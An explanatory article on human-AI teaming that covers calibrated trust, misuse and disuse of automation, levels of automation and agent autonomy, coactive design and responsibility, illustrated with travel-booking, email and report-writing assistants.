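# Human-AI teaming for highly autonomous systems and how to design for well-placed trust

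## What a human-AI team is and what it means to trust one

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of joint work between people and AI systems that can act with little supervision. Most of the older evidence comes from cockpits, ships and factories, but booking a trip now raises the same problems. In September 2026, Booking.com backed the launch of Lola, an assistant that searches, compares prices and makes the reservation in one chat, according to 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026).

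Suppose a traveller asks such an assistant for four nights in New York in the second week of May, near the conference centre and within company policy. The request is vague, but a reservation has to be exact. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) points out that "within company policy" leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions govern the booking. The assistant settles these questions, reads through the fares, drops most of them, summarises the hotel's terms and pays with the traveller's card. She can check the city, dates and total at a glance, but she can't easily check the forty fares it dropped, whether "free cancellation" matches the hotel's actual terms, or whether the hotel is holding a room. She could redo the search, but then she would be doing the work she had handed over. So she relies on the assistant for most of the trip, and may not discover a mistake until she reaches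 the front desk. 24matins lists booking errors and inaccurate confirmations among the known limits of these systems.

### Automation, autonomy, agents and teams

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system that performs on its own a function that a human used to carry out. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a broader definition that also includes functions a person could conceivably perform. The broader definition fits the trip example better, since no human travel agent ever read every fare on the market.

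Autonomy means independence in carrying out a function, and both people and machines can have it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on military teams, raises two questions about it: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A spacecraft that enters safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, while a person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for the action ordered. The booking assistant might have wide autonomy to search and none to pay, a difference that a single autonomy score would hide.

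In current usage, an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by choosing and taking actions with tools, such as a search engine or a payment form. For example, an assistant that only suggests hotels is giving advice, but it works as an agent once it books one.

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. This mutual dependence separates a team from a person with equipment. The National Academies committee observes that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a helmet and a map without forming a team with them. The traveller and her assistant are a team because the assistant needs her dates to make the booking, which she needs in order to board.

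The committee reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" because he doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate it suggests and expects users to be misled. He prefers metaphors such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves the person's goals. The committee kept "team", replying that the word does not make the members equal in ability, responsibility or authority (search dogs already work in disaster-response teams), and that the need for coordination grows as systems become more capable. Both sides want the human in charge, but they disagree about what the word leads users to expect. Shneiderman's worry is serious because a label can raise people's trust without improving the system.

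### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. ("Agent" is broader here than above and covers any automation or person acting on someone's behalf.) Trust is needed only when both uncertainty and vulnerability are present. The traveller does not need to trust the assistant about a price she can see on the airline's own page, or about an itinerary she will never book.

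Lee and See place trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, such as accepting an answer or leaving an action unchecked. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all interfere along the way. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it performs and behaves on the task in question.

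Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a system that wasn't trustworthy: they went on trusting the ship's navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also give the opposite case, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. Trust can also exist without reliance. The traveller may think well of the assistant and still book by phone because her employer requires it. And if a cancelled flight strands her at midnight, with a two-hour wait on the airline's phone line, she may let the assistant rebook her while doubting that it will get it right, though her click would look the same as that of someone who trusted it completely.

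Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) offer a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most, combines them by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and that this produces the willingness. This would explain a gap in the travel industry figures in webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026), where 71% of travellers are comfortable letting AI generate initial ideas but only half would let it make a booking or handle a disruption. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the booking-software company Travelport, told Mills that the bar for trust rises sharply as soon as people commit their money. On this account, the attitude can stay the same while the risk changes. Travellers may instead think, perhaps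 correctly, that the assistant is worse at booking than at suggesting ideas. The survey figures cannot show which explanation is right.

People base their trust on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as the traveller's last five bookings. Process is how it works, such as how it ranks hotels. Purpose is why its designers built it. If an assistant's maker earns a commission on each room, the assistant may not serve quite the same goal as the traveller, which is a reason to doubt the "shared goal" in the definition of a team. Trust that rests on only one of these kinds of information is fragile. The traveller can learn little from five good bookings about what will happen when a flight is cancelled, which Jordan called the hardest part of servicing trips with AI.

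### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Calibrated trust is different from confidence calibration, which is a statistical property of the probabilities a system attaches to its own answers. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also have specificity, meaning that it varies by function and over time instead of applying uniformly to the whole system.

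Trust can be accurate on average and still be misplaced on particular tasks. In an invented example, the assistant gets flight dates right 99 times in 100 and refund terms right 80 times in 100, and the traveller expects it to be right about nine times in ten on everything. Her expectation is almost perfect over an equal mix of the two, but she will still waste effort checking dates and accept refund terms that are wrong one time in five.

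### Misuse, disuse, abuse and complementarity

Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and an industry researcher, gave the field its vocabulary for what goes wrong. Their 1997 review distinguishes four terms:

- **Use** is a person's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- **Misuse** is overreliance, which shows up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglect or underuse of automation.
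- **Abuse** is the work of designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

A company commits abuse in this sense when it closes its travel desk and has employees approve itineraries they cannot check. Parasuraman and Riley warn that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a careless employee there may not be the main cause of the trouble.

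Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. If 10 bookings in 10,000 contain a serious error, and a warning catches all ten but also goes off on 1% of the sound ones, there will be about 100 false warnings and 10 true ones. A traveller who looks into every warning will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and will probably stop looking. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers cause this when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is.

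For single decisions, overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms depend on the outcome, so a sensible decision can still count as overreliance. A traveller who never checks a date that is right 99 times in 100 will overrely about once in a hundred trips, though skipping the check may have been reasonable given the effort of checking. Automation bias is a more specific failing, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, where the person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

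People form human-AI teams in the hope of complementarity, which means that the team does better than either the human or the AI would alone. The National Academies committee thinks a team will achieve this only if its human members can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee complementarity. The National Academies committee cites conflicting experimental results, and work showing that calibration makes no difference when the person and the system perform well and badly on the same cases. Suppose the traveller would choose correctly in 80 cases out of 100 and the assistant in 90. If the assistant's 10 errors all fall among her 20, the pair cannot get more than 90 right by choosing between their answers. If they never err on the same case, perfectly placed trust would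 get them to 100. The committee also relays the point that a person can be right to rely on a system that does a task worse than they would, when this frees them for something more important.

### Three kinds of uncertainty in agents

Nearly everything so far would also apply to an autopilot. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents built on large language models are a different kind of partner. Engineers could characterise how earlier systems could fail, and those systems' decision rules stayed the same until someone deliberately changed them. Agents lack this stability, and the paper distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that result.

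Trajectory uncertainty is uncertainty about what the agent will do next. It arises within a single task, and nobody can fully resolve it before the task is over, because the agent revises its plan as results come in. On the New York trip, the agent might buy a cheap non-refundable fare and only then discover that every hotel near the conference centre is full on the first night. Each step looked reasonable at the time, but the early purchase limited the remaining options, and a traveller who sees only the finished itinerary will wonder why her hotel is forty minutes away.

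The user faces epistemic uncertainty about whether each output is well founded. The sentence "free cancellation until 6 p.m. the day before" reads the same whether the agent took it from the hotel's terms or produced it because hotels often offer something like it, so the traveller cannot judge it by its fluency. Descriptions such as "a quiet area" and "good value" depend on who is asking and are not simply true or false, so the traveller has to judge whether they fit her.

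Regime uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the agent will behave the same way next time. An assistant that asked before every payment in spring might, after an update, pay for anything under a set limit without asking. Memory can have the same effect. If the agent stored the fact that a traveller once took a 6 a.m. flight for a funeral, it may now rank dawn departures first, though she never said she preferred them. The agent's access to tools can also change. In November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026). An agent that could book United flights in October might have fewer flights to choose from in December, with no change to its name or chat window. This kind of uncertainty seems the most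 damaging to trust as Lee and See describe it, because a good track record is evidence of future behaviour only while the same system is running.

These problems may not be new, since human travel agents also improvise, misstate refund terms and change their habits. Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates but not AI agents. This is plausible, but their paper is a conceptual commentary and does not measure how often any of the three behaviors causes harm.

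### From supervisory control to language-model agents

The field began with the study of people supervising machines. The term "supervisory control" was first used in 1934 for the way human workers in a production team divided their functions. By the 1970s engineers were using it for a person who sets a system's goals, monitors whether it is running normally and steps in when it is not. Autopilots and missile defence fitted this description, as did the research on misuse and disuse. As machine learning improved, people began to describe machines as partners, above all in the US military. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) report that the Defense Department wanted machines that could anticipate their human teammates' capabilities and intentions. They judged the systems of the day to be "still largely tools and not true teammates", and found that much of the research on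 trust had studied automated or traditional expert systems, with notably less on autonomous ones.

Language-model agents have since taken over the kinds of tasks that the older work gave to a human planner. A person can now state a goal in ordinary words and let the system break it into steps, which is more like delegating to a colleague than monitoring a gauge. The supervisors in the older studies were often pilots and plant operators trained on the system they supervised, whereas anyone with a phone can now ask an agent to arrange a trip. Lou and colleagues say that it is often unclear which findings from the earlier, bounded systems apply to agents.

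## Dividing the work between person and system

Anyone who designs an agent has to decide, as the designers of autopilots did, which parts of the job the system does, which parts the person does, and who has the last word on each. Engineers call this function allocation. Their early method was to list what people and machines are each good at and assign tasks accordingly. In the list that the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces, the machine's strengths include quick responses to control signals, smooth and precise use of great force, and deductive reasoning.

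The lists were less useful than they looked. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, point out that a person's or a machine's suitability for a task changes with the situation, and that automating one subtask creates new dependencies around it. If an AI assistant takes over scheduling someone's meetings, she no longer trades emails about dates, but she has to tell the assistant about the school run that isn't in her calendar and notice when it books a meeting at that time.

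### Ten levels of automation

The lists also treated each task as belonging to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale between the two. They were studying underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed without human help, so it was more practical to add some computer help to a remote arm. In their MIT laboratory, T. L. Brooks was building a partly automatic system that let an operator place the arm on a nut, record the motions for unscrewing it, and have the computer repeat them until the nut came free. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the stick.

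Their original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually condense it. Applied to choosing a hotel, the ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help, and the traveller does everything.
2. It lists all the available hotels.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It books the recommended hotel if she approves.
6. It books the hotel unless she vetoes it within a set time.
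7. It books the hotel and always tells her afterwards.
8. It books the hotel and tells her only if she asks.
9. It books the hotel and tells her only if its own rules call for it.
10. It decides and books without reference to her at all.

A level 5 assistant books only if the traveller approves, whereas a level 6 assistant books unless she objects, so it will spend her money even if she is asleep when its message arrives. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same authority to book and differ only in what she learns afterwards. The scale therefore mixes how much the system may do with how much the person is told about it, which makes it hard to read as a measure of one quantity.

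### A level for each stage of the work

The ten levels mostly describe a decision and what follows it, and have little to say about the work that comes before. An assistant that leaves the final choice to the traveller may still have dropped forty fares that she never saw. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages, each with its own level:

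- gathering information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Hospitals, for example, can automate each stage separately. One device may alert a nurse to an abnormal heart rhythm, another may combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a drug, and an infusion pump may deliver it. A hospital can fully automate the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic treatment.

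To use the model, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and then considers how it would affect the person's mental workload and awareness of the situation, how complacent they may become, and whether their skills would fade. The designer next considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes, and may choose a lower level because of either. This order reflects Parasuraman and colleagues' view that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

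### Levels for cars and for AI agents

The best-known scale today is SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may sound warnings. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could. The largest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 they no longer have to watch the road while the car drives itself.

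*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by what the user does. In its example, one agent with a fixed model and tools gets the same request at each level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis herself. She can also take over any part of the agent's work. At level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent runs the project and asks for her knowledge and preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the work over.

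At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. Levels 3 and 4 can look similar on screen. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5, the user is an *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

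Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A developer who runs an agent at level 4 or 5 is therefore not promising that it can cope with its own failures, as a manufacturer does by calling a car level 4. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developers want the user to learn the skill, and a weak one can work unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision.

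This is a useful correction to the habit of giving each stronger model more autonomy, but the proposed test is poorly suited to it. A tester first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. One agent might need the user because its developers made it ask, and another because it cannot do the task, but the test would give both the same level.

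Anyone comparing scales for agents also has to check whether a label describes the user's role or the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng's scale, the *user* is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3, so two teams could agree on a "level 3 consultant" and build different products.

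### An example: an assistant that manages email

Suppose the owner of a small building firm wants an assistant to handle her email. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work across the four stages, based on three considerations: how serious a mistake would be, whether she could undo it, and whether she could catch it.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
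| Gathering | Reads all incoming mail and moves newsletters and probable spam to a side folder | High | A hidden message from a client could cost her a job, but the message stays in the folder and she can skim it once a day |
| Analysing | Summarises long threads and flags deadlines, with a link to the sentence behind each one | Fairly high | A misread deadline is expensive, but she can correct it until she acts on it, and checking takes one click |
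| Choosing | Drafts one reply to each message that needs one | Medium | A draft may contain a wrong price, but it does no harm until it goes out, and she knows her clients well enough to judge most drafts |
| Acting: filing | Archives and labels finished threads without asking | High | A misfiled thread costs her a few minutes, and she can search for it and move it back |
| Acting: sending | Sends a reply only after she approves it | Low | A quote may bind the firm and she cannot call it back, so her check has to come first |

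The action stage has two rows because mistakes in filing and sending have such different consequences. Even within sending, a note that says "we have your drawings, thank you" could go out without approval, but a quote for a new roof should not.

Small changes to the product can justify different levels of automation. If the assistant held every outgoing message for ten minutes, the owner could stop some mistakes before they went out, and a veto might be enough for routine replies. If it deleted spam instead of moving it, the high level at the gathering stage would be hard to defend, because she could no longer find a client's message that it had mistaken for spam. Her ability to check also varies within a single draft, since she can judge the tone at a glance but has to open the estimate to check a price.

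### When the automation fails

Designers could choose levels of automation more easily if they knew how higher automation affects people. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or if its help extended to a later stage. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, to measure whether performance rose or fell with the degree of automation.

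When the automation worked, people tended to perform better on the main task with more of it (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments). Nine experiments also measured performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. In those cases, the more automation they had been using, the worse they tended to do (−0.34). The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. People also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing as automation increased (−0.29 across 11 experiments), although four of those experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

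The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between systems that analyse information and systems that also select an action. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they are readier to take over. In the email example, drafting replies lies just past this boundary. An owner who has only approved drafts for six months may know less about her own projects than one who read good summaries and wrote the replies herself.

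The −0.90 correlation deserves caution because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The other four of the six report no result for the main task after a breakdown. Every figure is also limited by the ranking method. The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore show how consistently performance fell after a breakdown, but not how far it fell.

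Most of the participants were students, and only three of the experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing complex systems in use instead of predicting performance from laboratory data. The experiments also leave a gap for email, because they measured a total breakdown, which a user notices at once. If an email assistant keeps working but quotes last year's price, the owner might not notice for weeks.

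Still, the direction of the result is plausible. Onnasch and colleagues found no safe middle level at which people get the benefits of automation without the drawbacks. If someone must be able to take over in an emergency, they advise keeping that person involved in at least some of the decisions and actions, even though this somewhat reduces routine performance.

### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. A mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and the operator may control some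 and delegate others, so the system can be at several levels at once. For example, in Feng's terms, the email assistant's user is an observer when it files messages and an approver when it sends them.

The task force wanted designers to replace levels with a written account of which functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer. It wanted this division to change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the user, since a vehicle operator and a mission commander need different things from the same drone. It also wanted designers to state the trade-offs explicitly. For example, a system that plans efficiently may commit its users to a wrong plan that is hard to revise.

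Bradshaw and colleagues supply a deeper reason why one scale misleads. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more of the first than engineers allowed them of the second. Because a mistake could have ended the mission, a large team on Earth managed the rovers closely and left some of their capabilities unused. The opposite mismatch, a machine with a lot of freedom and not enough competence, is the more dangerous one. On a single scale of autonomy a designer could not tell which of the two mismatches a system has. (Interdependence analysis, which maps what each party needs from the other, grew out of this line of criticism.)

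Critics also say that levels encourage people to expect less human work at each step up. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, call this a myth of military automation because operators take on the extra job of monitoring the machine. The Defense Science Board found that some military units needed more staff to work around the limits of their unmanned systems. Experimental results are mixed. In the 2014 meta-analysis, 12 experiments measured self-reported workload, which fell with more automation in six, showed no relation to it in four, and rose in two. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found about the same workload in partly automated cars as in manual driving.

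Ben Shneiderman, who also objects to calling machines teammates, rejects the assumption that more automation must reduce human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a good design can score high on both. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure hundreds of times a minute, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override any setting. The email assistant could likewise sort thousands of messages under rules that its user can read, change and undo. This view seems right for a job as a whole, and it is probably the more useful way to think about a product. It works less well for a single decision. If the user and the assistant disagree about whether to send a reply now, one of them has to prevail, so the old scale from human control to automation still applies.

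Defenders of levels reply that critics expect too much of the levels. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the 1978 work was never intended to guide design, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, goes further and defends their value to designers. He argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of David Kaber's doubts about its usefulness. Wickens is hardly neutral, since he helped write both the four-stage model and the 2014 meta-analysis.

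People also keep using levels because they need a shared way to discuss a design before it exists. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its five levels of AI help with programming to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to classify the agents that a company builds for itself, and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. A risk officer with two hundred agents to review cannot begin with a full analysis of each, but rough levels at least let the officer review the unattended ones first.

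Much of the disagreement goes away when levels describe individual functions rather than whole systems. The Defense Science Board objected most strongly to using levels as a roadmap for moving each new machine to a higher level, and the four-stage model does not support that use. It is still unclear whether a system's level predicts how well people will perform with it, and 18 mostly small-scale laboratory experiments cannot settle that question for agents.

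### Who answers for the outcome

Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people are responsible for the consequences of a system's actions, even when a designer has given it authority to act, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate. When a person and a system share authority, the practical problem is to work out which person is responsible.

Suppose the email assistant copies last year's price into a quote and the owner approves it with a tap. She made the decision, but if the approval screen showed only the first two lines of the message, a good part of the blame belongs to the developer, who chose what she would see. Parasuraman and Riley would call that choice abuse of automation. Or suppose her office manager had switched on automatic sending for "routine" replies, and the assistant classed the quote as routine. Nobody approved that quote, so the office manager is responsible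 for the rule, and perhaps the developer for a classifier that could not distinguish a quote from a thank-you note.

The user's nominal role can be a poor guide to responsibility. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may drift into rubber-stamping. If a user could not realistically have refused an approval, giving it shifts the blame to her without giving her any control. Their level 5 observer can fairly be held responsible for starting the agent and for failing to switch it off, but hardly for each step in between, because she cannot change individual steps. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so a job can have an approver without any human having looked at it. This happens if the email assistant hands a job to a calendar agent and then approves its work.

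It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could see, understand and change in time, and whoever set up the arrangement responsible for the rest. Following the Defense Science Board's advice to allocate responsibilities as explicitly as functions would make this much easier to apply. The building firm would add a column to the table and name a responsible person in every row before the assistant sends its first email.

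## Making the system understandable, predictable and steerable

When people and AI systems divide up work, their parts still depend on each other. The builder can judge a quote only if she can see where the assistant got the price, and her correction is of little use if the next draft repeats the mistake. Some researchers start from these dependencies and decide who does what afterwards.

### What a team player has to do

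*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people need to work together. They need a *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue the shared goal, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another well enough to plan their own actions, and to direct one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

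Common ground takes work even with good equipment. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called to check.

To be a team player, on this account, a machine has to:

1. take part in a Basic Compact, which includes giving notice when it can't do its share
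2. model what the other participants intend and whether they are in difficulty
3. be predictable, and predict the others
4. accept direction
5. make its status and intentions obvious
6. interpret other people's signals about theirs
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. plan jointly, treating every plan as provisional
9. help direct attention to what matters
10. help keep down the cost of coordination

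Some of these requirements conflict. An agent that adapts to its user's habits becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues suspect that users will then hesitate to adapt to it. Keeping people informed can also conflict with sparing their attention, as aircraft automation shows. When ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot can compensate without any sign to the crew until it nears its limit, and the crew may then take over too late. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but these alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

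Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into a human Basic Compact, and thought that agents might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since become much better at reading signals and discussing goals, but Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that fluent interaction alone does not establish shared understanding. For example, an agent that replies "Got it, I'll keep to last year's format" may be referring to a different year's report than the user is.

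### Coactive design

A developer can't build "common ground" directly. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a method for turning such ideas into specific features. The method is based on interdependence, which they call hard when one party can't do the job without the other, and soft when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone warns a colleague that it has started to rain. They suspect that managing soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones.

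Each remedy can create a new dependency. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer lacks navigation, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues sort the resulting needs under three headings:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
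- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named observability and directability as the two basic requirements. Their idea of observability included seeing what a machine will do next, so the newer scheme mostly gives predictability its own heading.

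The method starts with an ordinary list of subtasks and the knowledge or skill each one requires. The designer then lists the possible arrangements, with one party performing a subtask and the others supporting. The designer records whether each performer can do the subtask reliably, can do it unreliably, can only contribute, or can't do it at all, and whether each supporter's help is impossible, required, useful for reliability or useful for speed. The results show where the parties could help each other. The designer chooses which of these relationships to support and works out what each one requires.

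Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot by Terrence Fong, which could avoid obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through them. A remote operator could judge better. To help, the operator had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before going on, and the answer had to change the robot's path. Fong met all three needs with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

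### A table for an agent that writes a report

Suppose a transport officer at a town council asks an agent to research and draft a report on whether a 20 mph limit would reduce injuries. In the first four rows below, the agent performs each task and she supports it, and in the last row they swap roles.

| Subtask | Agent | Officer | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Can only contribute | Required, because she knows which streets the council can change | The agent shows its interpretation, always waits for her reply before searching, and works from her edited version |
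| Find studies | Can do it, but misses some | Adds reliability, because she knows of unpublished surveys by nearby councils | She can see what it kept and dropped, knows when the search will end, and can add or strike a study |
| Extract figures | Can do it, with some misreadings | Adds reliability by checking figures against the page | Each figure links to its passage, the agent always marks figures it calculated itself, and her corrections carry through to the draft |
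| Write the draft | Can do it reliably | Adds speed by supplying an old report as a model | She sees the outline, the agent keeps to it, and she can change one part without disturbing the rest |
| Check paper accident records | Can't do it, but can list the dates to look up | Does it herself | She sees why each date matters and can change the list, and she tells the agent when to expect the results so that it leaves a gap instead of guessing |

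Only the first and last rows describe hard interdependence. If the officer has one spare hour, she should probably settle the question before polishing anything, because correct figures about the wrong streets won't help the council. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships they have chosen, and no more. A live feed of every page the agent opens would add observability but bury the list of dropped studies. The ratings are also only as good as the designer's knowledge of the agent's reliability at each subtask.

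The last step of the method is to check how each new feature affects the rest of the table. A "write the whole report" button, for example, would spare the officer several interruptions but also remove every point at which she could help.

Johnson and colleagues ran into this problem in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Their team recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back, but the robot couldn't verify its grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. After many failures, they played the script one step at a time and displayed each action before it happened. But any failure still meant aborting and writing a new script, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

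The operator used these options often. Across five hose runs, the team used about ten scripts per run, and only half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check the robot and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered from all eight. Overall, the team scored 52 out of 60 points and finished first among 26 teams, ahead of the runner-up's 39.

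The victory is weak evidence for the method. Johnson and colleagues were on the winning team, which also worked hard on its walking software. Every team operated the same simulated robot, but no comparison changed only the interface. The history of the script is more persuasive because one team tried three designs on one task, although the paper gives no failure rates for the first two. Removing manual controls because people rarely use them is also risky. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the joint-by-joint controls used for the other 1%.

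### Situation awareness and shared mental models

Coactive design identifies what a person needs to observe, but information on a screen is useful only if the person takes it in. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, infers their objective from their spacing and location, and judges how likely they are to attack.

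The transport officer might perceive that her agent has read twelve studies, understand that nine of them cover large cities, and foresee that its recommendation won't suit a small town. A progress bar reading "12 studies reviewed" would help only with the first level, perception.

Team members also need compatible understandings of the task, the roles, the equipment and what might go wrong, which psychologists call shared mental models. People build these through training, briefings and working together, and can then anticipate each other's needs without much discussion. The models don't have to be identical. The officer needn't know how the agent ranks search results, but both need the same understanding of which streets they are discussing.

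### Showing goals, reasons and projections

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's levels into a model of what an agent's interface should show its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its projections, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. (How to word that uncertainty is a problem of its own.)

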